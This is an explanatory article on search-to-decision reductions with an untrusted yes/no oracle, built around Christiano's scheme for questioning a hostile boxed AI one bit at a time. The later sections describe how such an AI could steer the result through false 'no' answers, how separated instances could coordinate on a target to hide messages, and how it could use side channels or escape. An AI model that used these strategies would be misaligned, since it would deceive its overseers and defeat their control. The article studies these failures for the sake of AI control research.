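# Search-to-decision reductions with an untrusted yes/no oracle

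## How yes/no answers add up to a full solution

A search-to-decision reduction is a procedure that finds a solution to a problem by asking a series of yes/no questions about it. The standard example from computational complexity theory concerns logical formulas. Someone who can always learn whether a formula can be made true can also find values for its variables that make it true, using about one question per variable. Textbooks use this to show that finding a solution is only slightly harder than knowing whether one exists. The same procedure also lets someone use a powerful source of answers while accepting only one bit from it at a time. In that case, unlike in the textbook one, it matters what the procedure returns when the source prefers one solution to another.

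### Decision problems, search problems and NP

The formulas in question have variables that take one of two values, 1 for true and 0 for false. A small one is

(x1 or x2) and (not x1 or x3).

Each bracket is a clause, and the formula is true when every clause has at least one true entry. An assignment gives every variable a value and can be written as a string of bits, so 010 means x1 = 0, x2 = 1, x3 = 0. If x1 is 0, the left-hand clause forces x2 to be 1, and x3 can be either value. If x1 is 1, the right-hand clause forces x3 to be 1, and x2 can be either value. So four of the eight possible strings make the formula true: 010, 011, 101 and 111.

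Whether a formula has a satisfying assignment is a decision problem, a question with a yes/no answer. This problem is called satisfiability, or SAT (3-SAT when no clause has more than three entries). The matching search problem is to find a satisfying assignment. A satisfying string is called a solution, or witness, and W is the set of all solutions of a given instance, here the four strings above.

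SAT belongs to a large class of problems called NP. *Notes on Complexity Theory* (Katz, 2011) defines a decision problem as being in NP if there is a fast checking program M such that the answer for an instance x is yes exactly when some string w exists with M(x, w) = 1. "Fast" means in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of x. The length of w must be bounded in the same way. For SAT, w is an assignment, and the checker substitutes it and tests whether every clause is true. *Decision, search, and optimization problems; self reducibility* (Hadzilacos, 2025) lists other NP problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, which asks whether some tour of the given cities costs at most b. There, w is the tour, and the checker adds up its costs. Membership in NP guarantees a fast way to check w, but not a fast way to find it.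 Whether a fast way to find w always exists is the P versus NP question, where P is the class of decision problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time.

What counts as a solution depends on the checker, and a decision problem can have many checkers. Bellare and Goldwasser (1994) point out in *The Complexity of Decision versus Search* that each decision problem in NP has a class of search problems, one for every relation between instances and witnesses that defines it. For SAT, one could require just a satisfying assignment, or the assignment plus the name of a variable that makes each clause true, and the yes/no question would be the same.

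Solving the decision problem is trivial given a program that solves the search problem, because the answer is yes if the program returns something that passes the check. The interesting direction is using yes/no answers to solve the search problem, which involves an oracle and a verifier. An oracle is a system that answers questions but whose workings the asker cannot inspect. Complexity theorists usually imagine it as a box that settles any instance of one fixed decision problem in a single step. The verifier, which is trustworthy but limited to polynomial time, writes the questions, collects the answers and checks the result.

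Katz's definition of a reduction requires the procedure to work for any oracle *deciding* the problem, meaning any oracle whose answers are all correct. The theorems about search and decision give no guarantee for an oracle that sometimes answers wrongly.

### The prefix-query algorithm

Suppose the verifier has a formula F with n variables and an oracle for SAT. The following procedure is the one Hadzilacos describes, with a final check added because the oracle is untrusted.

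1. Ask whether F has a satisfying assignment. If the answer is no, stop and report that there is none.
2. Put 0 in place of x1 and ask whether the formula that remains has a satisfying assignment. If yes, keep x1 = 0. If no, set x1 = 1.
3. Do the same with x2, leaving x1 at the value just chosen, and carry on to xn.
4. Substitute the finished string into F and see whether F is true.

Every question after the first is a prefix query, which asks whether some solution begins with given values. For example, asking whether F is still satisfiable with x1 = 0 and x2 = 1 is the same as asking whether some solution begins with 01. The verifier can send these queries to an ordinary satisfiability oracle, because a formula with a few values filled in is still a formula.

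The procedure takes n + 1 queries, or n in Katz's version, which starts from a formula already known to be satisfiable. The verifier's own work is n substitutions, each taking time proportional to the length of F. A formula with 300 variables needs 301 queries, while trying every assignment would mean checking about 2 × 10^90 of them.

Hadzilacos proves the procedure correct using the invariant that, after each step, the formula with the values chosen so far still has a solution. This holds at the start, once the oracle has answered yes to the whole formula. Suppose it holds just before step i. If the oracle answers yes for 0, at least one solution that agrees with the choices so far has a 0 in position i, so a solution remains after choosing 0. If it answers no, every solution that agrees with those choices has a 1 there, so choosing 1 rules none of them out. After n steps, every value has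 been chosen, so the string is a solution.

The output w is also the first solution in alphabetical order (with 0 before 1). If some solution u came earlier, then u would have a 0 and w a 1 at the first position where they differ. When the verifier asked whether any solution begins with their common prefix followed by 0, a truthful oracle would have answered yes, because u does. The verifier would then have kept the 0, which contradicts the 1 in w.

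On the three-variable formula the whole exchange looks like this.

| Question | What remains of the formula | Honest answer | Bits chosen so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there any solution? | (x1 or x2) and (not x1 or x3) | yes | none |
| Is there one beginning with 0? | x2 | yes | 0 |
| Is there one beginning with 00? | false | no | 01 |
| Is there one beginning with 010? | true | yes | 010 |

The output is 010. The verifier inferred that a solution begins with 01 from a yes about 0 and a no about 00, without asking about 01 directly, so it can rely on this only if both answers are correct. After the opening answer, each yes gives a 0 and each no gives a 1, so yes, no, yes becomes 010.

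The verifier found 010 rather than one of the other three solutions because of the order in which it tried variables and bits. Had it tried 1 before 0 at each position, it would have ended with 111. Had it tried 0 first but begun with x2, it would have ended with 101, and trying 1 first for x3 alone gives 011. Any solution of any formula comes out under some convention, since the verifier could try that solution's bit first at each position. But the verifier has to choose a convention before the solutions are known. A solution that a rule fixes in advance, such as "the first in alphabetical order", is a canonical solution, and with a truthful oracle the rule alone determines which one appears. Checking that 010 satisfies the formula takes one pass through the clauses. Checking that no solution comes before it is harder, because that depends on the oracle's no in the third row.

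### Self-reducibility

The algorithm works because fixing a variable in a SAT formula leaves a smaller SAT formula. More generally, a problem is self-reducible if one can settle an instance by settling smaller instances of the same problem. Harsha, Mitropolsky and Rosen, in *Downward Self-Reducibility in TFNP*, trace the idea to Trakhtenbrot, who introduced it in 1970 in computability theory, the study of what machines can compute with no time limit. Their version is very loose, since it lets an efficient procedure ask an oracle for the problem about any instance except the one it was given.

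Bodirsky and Guzmán-Pro (2025), in *On the Computational Power of Extensional ESO*, use a stricter definition. It requires an ordering of instances in which every query ranks below the input and no descending chain is longer than a polynomial in the size of its starting instance. Any chain of recursive queries therefore ends after polynomially many steps.

*Disjunctive* self-reducibility is the kind that matters most for search. The procedure either settles the instance without help or lists smaller instances, and the answer is yes exactly when at least one listed instance has the answer yes. SAT has this property because a formula is satisfiable exactly when it is satisfiable with x1 = 0 or with x1 = 1. Bodirsky and Guzmán-Pro show that search reduces to decision for every problem of this kind. Starting from an instance with the answer yes, the verifier asks the oracle about each instance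 on the list, moves to one that gets a yes, and repeats until it reaches an instance it can settle alone. The resulting sequence of instances is a solution in the NP sense, since anyone can check that each instance is on its predecessor's list and that the procedure answers yes on the last one without help.

*Downward* self-reducibility requires the queries to be shorter than the input, but the procedure may combine the answers in any way. Gajulapalli, Ghentiyala and colleagues (2025), in *Downward self-reducibility in the total function polynomial hierarchy*, describe it as a central tool for search-to-decision reductions. Some problems well beyond NP also have this property, such as deciding whether a formula that opens with "for every x1, there is an x2 such that", and so on, is true. Such a formula is true exactly when both halves (x1 = 0 and x1 = 1) are true, so one yes is not enough,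 but two shorter queries still decide it. Every downward self-reducible decision problem lies in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, because the recursion can reuse the same memory for each branch.

(The vocabulary varies. Katz and Hadzilacos call a problem "self-reducible" when search reduces to decision for it, which is the consequence and not the property just described.)

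Many problems in NP have no obvious analogue of filling in a variable, but Katz proves that search still reduces to decision for every NP-complete problem. A problem in NP is NP-complete if one can translate every other problem in NP into it in polynomial time without changing the answer. SAT was among the first known examples. The proof needs only one extra step, which is to translate each prefix query into a question the oracle can answer. Take the NP-complete problem of colouring a graph's vertices with three colours so that neighbours always differ. The prefix query "is there a valid colouring that starts red, blue, red?" is not a plain colouring question, because some colours are already in place. It is still a question in NP, because the rest of the colouring would be a short, checkable witness. The verifier can therefore translate it into a plain colouring question about some other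 graph, ask the oracle that question, and continue bit by bit as before. Bellare and Goldwasser add that this works whichever checker one uses to define the solutions of an NP-complete problem.

The translated graph may be bigger than the original, so the argument does not show that every NP-complete problem is downward self-reducible. Harsha and colleagues list this as an open question.

### Problems for which the reduction fails

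Factoring is the usual example of a search problem thought not to reduce to its decision problem, which in this case is "is this number composite?" Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena found a polynomial-time test for primes, so this decision problem is in P and the verifier can compute the oracle's answers alone. If a chain of such answers led to the factors, factoring would be easy, and Hadzilacos points out that much of cryptography rests on the hope that it is not.

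Bellare and Goldwasser confirmed the suspicion, conditional on an assumption about very long computations. Let EE be the class of decision problems that an ordinary algorithm can settle in 2^(c·2^n) steps for some constant c, where n is the length of the input. Let NEE be the corresponding class for nondeterministic algorithms, which can guess a witness and then need only check it. EE and NEE are the double-exponential-time analogues of P and NP. Bellare and Goldwasser proved that if EE ≠ NEE, then NP contains a language (the set of yes-instances of a decision problem) for which search does not reduce to decision.

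The conclusion is strong because search counts as reducing to decision for a language if it does so for at least one of the relations that define the language. Failure therefore means failure for every possible notion of a solution. Earlier results had found problems only with particular relations. Selman, for instance, had proved from P ≠ NP alone that the bit-by-bit method can fail, because for some relation no polynomial-time procedure with an oracle for the language can tell whether a given prefix extends to a witness.

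The assumption EE ≠ NEE implies P ≠ NP, and Bellare and Goldwasser left open whether P ≠ NP alone would be enough. Impagliazzo and Sudan independently reached the same conclusion from a different assumption, NE ≠ coNE, which concerns single-exponential time. In 2025, Bodirsky and Guzmán-Pro still cited the result with its original condition. The result therefore remains conditional, though few complexity theorists expect it to be false, and the language constructed in the proof is artificial.

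The theorem limits only what a verifier can learn from an oracle for that particular language. A truthful oracle for any NP-complete problem, such as SAT, is enough to solve every search problem in NP, because each prefix query is itself a question in NP and can be translated into a question for that oracle. To factor a number, for example, the verifier can ask whether it has a factor between 2 and k, and use binary search over k to find one.

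### Why a yes is easier to back up than a no

All of this depends on truthful answers, and a yes is easier to verify than a no. A satisfying assignment proves that a formula is satisfiable, and the verifier can check it in one pass. Proving that a formula is unsatisfiable means showing that all 2^n assignments fail. Sometimes this is easy, as with the no for 00 in the example above, where setting x1 = 0 and x2 = 0 makes the clause (x1 or x2) false. But no known type of short certificate works for every unsatisfiable formula.

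The class coNP consists of problems whose no-instances have short, checkable witnesses. Unsatisfiability is in coNP because a satisfying assignment shows that a formula is a no-instance. If every unsatisfiable formula also had a short, checkable certificate, NP and coNP would be the same class. Harsha and colleagues note that researchers generally believe they differ, though there is no proof either way.

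This difference doesn't show when the oracle is truthful. Katz remarks that any problem in coNP reduces to any NP-complete problem if the asker may use an oracle freely, since it can ask the NP question and flip the answer. If the asker can only translate the question, so that a yes must remain a yes, this holds only if NP = coNP. The asker can rely on a flipped answer when it trusts the oracle, but that answer comes with no evidence that it is correct.

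An oracle can likewise prove a yes more easily than a no. If it can decide satisfiability, it can prove a yes by running the prefix-query algorithm on itself and handing over the satisfying assignment it finds. But Bellare and Goldwasser observed that to prove a no, in all the proof methods then known for the hardest coNP problems, the prover had to do more than decide the question, even when it could exchange messages with the verifier.

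A result of Gajulapalli and colleagues suggests that the search cannot be redesigned to avoid depending on "no" answers, at least for recursive procedures. If one could always find a satisfying assignment of a satisfiable formula by recursion through smaller formulas that are all satisfiable, then NP would equal coNP. If NP and coNP differ, as is usually believed, any such recursion must sometimes reach an unsatisfiable formula, and the procedure needs some way to detect this.

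In the prefix-query algorithm, if the oracle falsely answers yes, the verifier commits to a prefix that no solution has, so its final string will fail the check in step 4. A false no does not always cause the check to fail.

### An oracle with a preference

A verifier still has reason to query an untrusted oracle, because recent advances on 3-SAT don't let it find solutions efficiently on its own. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms that solve 3-SAT in subexponential time. They refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT needs at least 2^(εn) steps for some constant ε > 0. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives a running time of 2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))) for both algorithms, which is still far above any polynomial. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) estimates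 that even an improved version of Anthropic's method becomes faster than older methods on general 3-SAT only at around 2^(8.6 billion) variables. P versus NP was still open in late November 2026, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, an article about the proof of a related conjecture.

Now suppose that the oracle prefers a particular solution, w*. It is powerful enough to answer every query correctly, and may be able to survey all of W. It also knows the procedure, including the order of the variables, which value the verifier tries first, and the check at the end. We call it steering when the oracle chooses its answers so that the assembled string is w*. Some writers have proposed questioning an untrusted AI with this procedure, but the mathematics doesn't depend on what the oracle is made of.

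Such a preference can matter because a formula contains only the requirements somebody thought to write down. If the solutions encode computer programs that meet some specification, two programs can both pass the check and still behave quite differently in ways the specification doesn't cover. In the three-variable example, truthful answers lead to 010, but 111 also passes the final check, so an oracle that prefers 111 has a motive to answer untruthfully.

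## The view that one-bit questions leave the oracle no choice

Whether an oracle that prefers w* will act on that preference depends on what it would lose by lying. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, Paul Christiano (2010) argued that the asker can make the oracle lose more than it gains from every useful lie. His oracle was an AI far more intelligent than any human and hostile to humanity. He described it as a genie in a bottle, which can reach the world only through messages that the bottle's owner may screen first.

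### From whole proofs to single bits

Christiano wanted to use the genie for problems where a program can check an answer even if nobody knows how to find one. His main example was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers. An obvious precaution is to have a trusted program filter the AI's messages, so that only valid proofs reach its readers.

Christiano thought this was still dangerous. Any provable statement has a vast number of proofs, since a writer can reorder the lemmas, rename the variables and add unnecessary steps. An AI free to choose among them could hide a threat in a valid proof, or something that tricks its readers into giving it more power. In his preceding post, *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, he had already conceded that when a problem has several solutions, an AI can influence people through the one it chooses.

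Choosing one of N solutions conveys log2 N bits. The three-variable formula has four solutions, so whoever chooses among them can send two bits. A choice among 2^8000 solutions can carry a hidden message of 8,000 bits, or about a thousand characters, and checking that the solution is valid does not shorten the message. In the comments under Christiano's post, the user jimrandomh described the danger as correct information with "all of its degrees of freedom besides correctness optimized against you".

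Christiano's remedy was a filter that reports only whether it received a valid proof. Each question goes as follows.

1. The operator starts a fresh instance of the AI and asks it for a proof that meets some condition, such as having a certain length.
2. The instance has ten minutes to send a proof to the filter.
3. Exactly ten minutes after the start, the filter reports "yes" if it has received a valid proof that meets the condition, and "no" otherwise. Nobody reads the proof.
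4. The operator rewards the instance after a yes and punishes it after a no. Either way, that instance answers no more questions.

The fixed reply time matters because if the filter reported the answer immediately, the instance could choose when the answer arrived. Ten minutes contain 600 seconds, so an observer with a stopwatch would receive about nine bits from the timing in addition to the yes.

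One bit is of little use alone, so the search-to-decision reduction builds a proof from many one-bit answers. Because the proof's length isn't known in advance, the operator asks for a proof of length 1, then of length 2, and so on until an instance succeeds, which happens at length 10,000,000 in Christiano's illustration. The operator then builds a proof of that length with prefix queries. The result is the shortest proof the AI can find and, among those of that length, the first in alphabetical order.

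Christiano called this version very inefficient. By his count it takes two questions per bit, so the example needs about 20 million instances. At ten minutes each, run one after another, they would take about 380 years. The checking takes little computation by comparison. Jimrandomh estimated it at roughly n² steps in total for a proof of length n, against n × 2^n for trying every string.

### Why a false no doesn't pay

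The textbook reduction catches a false yes only at the final check. Here a false yes is impossible, because the filter reports yes only when it has a valid proof. An instance can mislead only by withholding a proof it could have sent.

The operator cannot tell this false no from an honest one and doesn't need to, since every no leads to the punishment. This includes honest instances that have no way to earn the reward, such as one asked for a one-bit proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A commenter called Jack worried that such instances might go on strike. Christiano replied that an instance without a proof has "literally no agency" because nothing it sends can change the filter's report, so it doesn't matter whether it is willing to cooperate.

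For an instance that does have a proof, let R be the value it places on the reward and P the value it places on the punishment. Let G be the most it could gain, by its own standards, from anything that later happens because of its false no. It will hand over the proof as long as

R − P > G.

Suppose the AI wants the search to return 111 as the solution of the three-variable formula. The instance asked for a solution beginning with 0 could send either 010 or 011, with the same effect, because the filter discards the string after checking it. To keep the search from ruling out 111, this instance would have to send nothing and be punished. The instance asked for a solution beginning with 10 would have to do the same, although it could have sent 101. Steering the search to 111 therefore requires two instances to give up rewards they could have earned.

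Jimrandomh's defence of the scheme generalises this. Let w be the first proof that the instances can find, ordering proofs by length and then alphabetically. Suppose the scheme outputs some other proof u. If u is longer than w, the instance asked for a proof of w's length sent nothing, though it could have sent w. If u and w have the same length, the instance asked about their common prefix followed by 0 could have sent w, as in the proof for the textbook algorithm. Either way, some instance accepted a punishment it could have avoided. If R − P > G holds for every instance, none of them does this, and the scheme outputs w.

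Christiano concluded that the genie had "exactly zero influence" over which solution emerged. Its abilities still matter, since a weaker AI might find only a longer proof, but its preferences among proofs do not. He admitted that the sense in which this holds is hard to formalise. The claim is exact for an all-powerful SAT oracle, since the output is then the canonical solution. But Christiano had in mind a very capable but not omniscient AI, and after an exchange in the comments he reworded his questions from whether a proof exists to whether the instance can find one. What an instance can find may depend on the question, because a prefix that earlier instances have established is also a hint. "The first proof the AI can find" is therefore less well defined than the first satisfying assignment of a formula.

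Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, asked why, if the incentives make the AI honest, one shouldn't just ask it in plain English for the shortest proof it can find. Christiano answered that punishing a lie requires detecting it, and he knew of no way to do that for the plain question. Oscar_Cunningham suggested that the AI could attach a second proof, showing that no shorter one exists. Christiano doubted that even an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis could do this, and thought there was probably no such proof short enough to check. His scheme avoids this familiar difficulty of backing up a no. It never asks for evidence, and instead leaves an instance worse off whenever it answers no.

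### The fast version

Christiano also sketched a version that needs far fewer questions, about 80 for a proof of length one trillion. The operator finds the length by binary search, asking for a proof no longer than some bound and halving the range after each answer. Since 2^40 is about 1.1 trillion, 40 questions are enough. The operator then adds random constraints, each of which rules out about half of the remaining proofs, and uses another 40 or so questions to find how many constraints leave only one proof. At ten minutes each, 80 questions take a little over 13 hours, and Christiano thought a small number of them could safely run in parallel.

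Eighty yes/no answers can distinguish at most 2^80 outcomes, too few to specify a trillion-bit proof, so the last instance has to send the whole proof through the filter. Christiano considered this safe only if the instance can think of just one message that will pass, so that its only choice is whether to send that message. The fast version relies on the constraints to leave a single proof, which is random rather than the alphabetically first one. It also gives up the slow version's simplest protection, that no text written by the AI ever gets past the filter.

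### What the argument needs

The filter must be sound, meaning that it never accepts an invalid proof. Because a hostile AI writes its input, no input may make it do anything except report yes or no. One commenter, RolfAndreassen, objected that the scheme just moves all the difficulty into the filter. But checking a formal proof is mechanical and far simpler than finding one. Another commenter thought that Gödel's incompleteness theorem ruled out a secure checker. The theorem shows that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. That limits programs that search for proofs, but a checker only has to go through the steps of the proof it is given.

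Christiano's own example has since severely tested proof checkers. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library verified it within a day using several independent checkers. Two of these come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The groups also ran the checks on an inert export, which kept the checkers away from any malicious code in the original files. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* notes that the proof could be wrong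 only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs.

So assuming a sound checker looks reasonable for formal mathematics, but the assumption is harder to meet where the requirements are difficult to write down precisely. Alpöge also published the full proof, an arrangement Christiano considered unsafe with a hostile AI. The checks establish that the proof is correct, but any other valid proof would also have passed them.

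The argument also fails if the AI can affect the outside world in any way other than through the filter's report. The fixed reply time keeps the AI from sending information through its timing, but a running computer also gives off heat and radiation. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano found it hard to say what a superintelligence could do with those. He proposed running the AI under fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer run an encrypted program without revealing anything about it except its length. The operator would then decrypt a single bit, which shows whether the output passed the check. Christiano noted that the known methods were very inefficient and that the computations involving the secret key might leak information.

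The argument depends most on its assumption about motives, which is that R − P > G for every instance, including one that expects its lie to help a later instance escape and take over the world. Christiano suggested building an AI whose only aim is to have its reward button pressed before its punishment button. Nothing that happens later can change which button was pressed first, so G is zero. An AI that wanted as many presses of the reward button as possible would be much less safe to question this way, because it might accept one punishment now if it trusted a future AI, freed with its help, to press the reward button many times.

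*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, a later paper, formalises a similar idea in a design called BoMAI. The paper describes an agent that acts only to maximise its reward for the current episode and cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room, which ends the episode. By then the agent has received all the reward it is designed to maximise, so it gains nothing from influencing the world. The design is far too demanding to run in practice.

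Christiano thought it much easier to give an AI a simple goal of this kind than to give it goals that are good for humanity. A commenter called DanArmak objected that an AI which rewrites itself to become more intelligent must keep its goal through every rewrite, and that this might be the hardest part of the problem. Christiano didn't claim to have solved this, but replied that it was far easier for a simple goal, though still difficult. Jimrandomh added that the humans must commit to finishing the procedure whatever they predict the instances will do. He argued that the instances could then gain nothing by coordinating their lies.

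Even if all of this holds, the scheme protects only against the AI's influence over which solution is chosen. Christiano warned of trouble "if a generic solution to your constraint satisfaction problem will destroy the world". For example, almost all cancer cures might also wipe out humanity. An operator who asks for a cure would then get a deadly one even if the AI had no influence over the choice.

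Christiano later withdrew the argument. Around 2012 the commenter Wei Dai asked whether he still believed it. Christiano answered that he had learned much since writing the post and that the scheme didn't work, but that the preceding post about the box had held up surprisingly well. The post now carries the note "This scheme doesn't work at all" and links to remarks by Wei Dai and another commenter, cousin_it.

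## The view that the oracle can pick the solution by falsely answering no

Christiano's defence concerns what an oracle would want to do. The verifier has much less protection against what the oracle is able to do. An oracle that can answer no to any query can make the prefix-query algorithm return any solution in W, and that solution will pass the final check. In the comments on *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, a user called apophenia pointed out that the AI can use false no answers to send "choosable bits", because a no comes without proof.

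### The steering strategy

The oracle picks a target w* from W and answers every question as if w* were the only solution. For a prefix query, it answers yes if w* begins with the prefix and no otherwise.

The earlier formula, (x1 or x2) and (not x1 or x3), has the solutions 010, 011, 101 and 111. If the verifier tries 0 before 1, the four possible targets lead to the following exchanges after the opening yes.

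| Target | Answers about each prefix | False answers |
|---|---|---|
| 010 | 0: yes; 00: no; 010: yes | none |
| 011 | 0: yes; 00: no; 010: no | the no about 010 |
| 101 | 0: no; 10: yes; 100: no | the no about 0 |
| 111 | 0: no; 10: no; 110: no | the noes about 0 and 10 |

In every row, the verifier ends up with the target, which satisfies the formula. Reaching 010 takes no false answers, 011 and 101 take one each, and 111 takes two.

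The oracle never needs a false yes, because it answers yes only about prefixes of w*, which is a solution. It could supply w* as evidence each time. The strategy therefore also gets past Christiano's filter. Most of the textbook correctness proof still holds, because w* fits the chosen bits after each step. Only the proof that the output comes first in alphabetical order fails, because it relied on every no being true.

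To steer the search to w*, the oracle must give one false no for each position where w* has a 1 but some solution matches w* up to that point and then has a 0. The number of false noes can't exceed the number of 1s in w*. It also can't exceed |W| − 1, because each false no rules out at least one solution that no earlier one had ruled out. If every assignment satisfies a formula with 300 variables, steering the search to the string of 300 ones takes 300 false noes.

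But with 300 variables, even a single false no gives the oracle up to 300 alternatives to the honest result, because it can lie at any one of up to 300 points and answer truthfully otherwise. Christiano's slow version also searches for the length of the proof. Steering it to a longer proof requires one more false no for every shorter length at which an instance had a proof to send.

### Why different questions don't help

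Making the questions harder to anticipate, by shuffling the variables or asking about random sets of strings, does not stop the oracle from picking the solution. The reason is easier to see in a more general version of the verifier's task. *The Query Complexity of Witness Finding* (Kawachi, Rossman and Watanabe, 2016) studies an asker who must find a member of a hidden, nonempty set W of n-bit strings by asking yes/no questions about W. *Query Complexity and Error Tolerance of Witness Finding Algorithms*, by the same three authors, considers questions of the form "does W contain any member of Q?", where Q can be any set of strings. A prefix query is the special case where Q is the set of all strings that begin with certain bits.

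Let A be any procedure that learns about W only through yes/no questions and checks nothing except its final string. It may use randomness and may choose each question based on earlier answers. Consider two runs of A with the same random choices. In the first, A questions the steering oracle, and the set of solutions is W. In the second, A questions an honest oracle, and w* is the only solution.

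A's first question is the same in both runs, since A has learned nothing yet. The steering oracle answers it exactly as the honest one does when w* is the only solution, so A's next question is also the same, and so on until A produces its final string. If A finds the solution of one-solution problems with probability 0.99, it returns w* with probability at least 0.99 when the oracle steers. w* passes the final check because it also belongs to the real W.

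A could prevent the oracle from picking the solution only by being bad at problems with one solution, which would make it a poor search procedure. The argument holds whichever questions A asks. If A asks whether W has exactly one member, the oracle must also falsely answer yes, but the two runs still match.

Shuffling does change the number of lies the oracle needs. Suppose the target is 111 and the verifier asks about x3 first, then x2, then x1, still trying 0 before 1. The oracle must then answer no falsely three times, because the solutions 010, 101 and 011 make yes the correct answer to the first, second and third questions. If the verifier tries 1 before 0, the oracle doesn't need to lie. The output is 111 in both cases. With an honest oracle, a random order would have made the output unpredictable, but a steering oracle can force its target whatever the order, so the alphabetical rule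 no longer holds either.

Fixing all the questions in advance doesn't help either, because the steering oracle can still answer all of them as if w* were the only solution. It also takes more questions. Kawachi and colleagues proved that, for several natural classes of question, an asker who cannot adapt to the answers needs a number of questions that grows like n², compared with n + 1 for the prefix-query algorithm.

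Asking the same question repeatedly works against an unreliable oracle but not against a steering one, which gives the same false no every time. In *Fast Witness Extraction Using a Decision Oracle*, Björklund, Kaski and Kowalik (2015) studied fast randomised algorithms that never give a false yes but may give a false no with probability up to 1/4. If the errors are independent, asking 20 times and accepting any yes leaves about one chance in a trillion of missing a solution. Björklund and colleagues devised a more efficient method, and their program found a 14-vertex path in a 2,000-vertex graph within a minute on a laptop.

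Theorists have also studied oracles that give a limited fraction of wrong answers. *Witness Finding in the Black-Box Setting* describes a method that tolerates errors in up to a 1/2 − ε fraction of the answers, using on the order of n/ε² questions and producing a list of about 1/ε² candidates. The method is designed to find a solution despite the errors. A steering oracle always lets the verifier find a solution, so the problem is instead that the oracle chooses which one.

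### Measuring the oracle's freedom

The oracle can make the search return any member of W, so it has log2|W| bits of choice, as much as if it sent the whole solution in one message.

The oracle could still pick the solution when each reply carries only one bit, because the verifier asks many questions and the replies add up. A filter that cuts every message to one bit limits what the oracle can convey at each step, but it doesn't limit the total below log2|W| bits unless something else ensures that the answers are true.

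The oracle doesn't have a free choice at every step, though. On the way to 010, it can choose the value of x1, since solutions exist with either value, and later the value of x3. It has no such choice about x2, because no solution begins with 00, and a false yes there would make the final check fail. (The oracle can always sabotage the search in this way, or by denying at the start that there is any solution. That gives it one more possible outcome, but not another solution.)

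### Four ways out

A verifier can try to break the premises of the indistinguishability argument. One premise is that the verifier has no information about W except the oracle's answers. In practice it also has the formula, and for three variables it could find all the solutions by hand. It usually can't do this for a large formula, but it may still have useful information about W.

If the verifier already knows a solution other than w*, it can catch some false answers. For example, a verifier that has 010 knows that a no about the prefix 0 is false. An oracle that knows which solution the verifier has can avoid this by answering as if W contained only that solution and w*. The prefix-query algorithm then returns whichever of the two comes first in its order, so the known solution protects the verifier against every target that comes later. Tests that compare the oracle's answers with one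 another are meant to give similar protection without a known solution.

Knowing the size of W can also help expose a lie. Suppose the verifier knows that the three-variable formula has four solutions. If the oracle's answers lead to 111, it has denied that any solution begins with 0, 10 or 110. Only one assignment could then be a solution, so at least one answer must be false. Answers that lead to 101 leave three possible solutions, which is also too few. But answers that lead to 011 leave five, and the verifier would need further questions to expose the lie. |W| is hard to determine reliably, and an estimate from the oracle would be open to the same manipulation.

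The verifier could also require proof of every no. *Pseudo-deterministic Proofs* (2017) defines a suitable guarantee. With high probability, an honest prover leads the verifier to one particular solution, and a dishonest prover can lead it only to that same solution or to no output. Under this guarantee, a dishonest oracle could make the search fail but couldn't choose the solution.

Finally, the operator can make a false no disadvantageous to the oracle that gives it, without making it detectable, as Christiano proposed. The indistinguishability argument doesn't refute this, because it shows only that an oracle can steer, while Christiano claimed that his instances would have no incentive to. But a single oracle that answers all the questions could accept the punishments to get w*, which is why he used a separate instance for every question.

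### Instances that cannot communicate

Separating the instances doesn't stop them from carrying out the strategy. To answer a prefix query, an instance needs only w* and the prefix, which is in the query. If all the instances can work out the same w* independently, they don't need to exchange messages.

A commenter called jsteinhardt suggested that the instances could all choose the same target by following a rule such as "the lexicographically first proof that contains some pernicious message to humanity", where "lexicographically" means alphabetically. In the three-variable example, suppose the message is the pair 11. The solutions that contain it are 011 and 111, so every instance takes 011 as the target. The instance asked about 0 sends 011 to the filter and earns its reward. The instance asked about 00 has nothing valid to send. The instance asked about 010 could send 010, but it stays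 silent and accepts the punishment, so the search ends at 011.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a more general version of this worry. He argued that the instances could predict one another because their situations were similar, and could settle on a Schelling point, an option that stands out enough for everyone to choose it without discussion. He thought they wouldn't need similar goals, as long as each did better by coordinating. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, advised thinking of all the instances as making a single decision that determines what each one does.

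Wei Dai's post *Towards a New Decision Theory* sets out an assumption that supports this way of thinking. If two programs always produce the same output from the same input, whoever chooses the output of one also settles the output of the other, even if no signal passes between them. On this assumption, an instance that considers staying silent is in effect choosing a policy for every instance that reasons as it does.

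Christiano replied that steering would fail even if the instances could coordinate freely, because at least one of them would still have to make a sacrifice, and the others could not compensate it. The instance asked about 010 gives up its reward so that 011 can be the result. If it cares only about its own reward, it has no reason to follow a plan that includes this step.

Jimrandomh made the same point by comparing the situation with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. He argued that there is no such shared benefit here, because instances that care most about avoiding punishment would rather all answer truthfully than all lie. But he doubted that a real AI would have such preferences, since an AI that took over the universe might find some unforeseen way to undo its punishment.

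The commenter nshepperd described a case in which the sacrifice would be worthwhile. Suppose one instance wants paperclips, another staples and a third buckets. They let through only a proof with a hidden message that leads people to release an AI, which then makes some of each. Each instance gets less than it would by ruling alone, but perhaps enough to outweigh the punishment. Christiano agreed that this would defeat the scheme, and said the operator had to choose goals that made it impossible, such as producing one's first paperclip as soon as possible.

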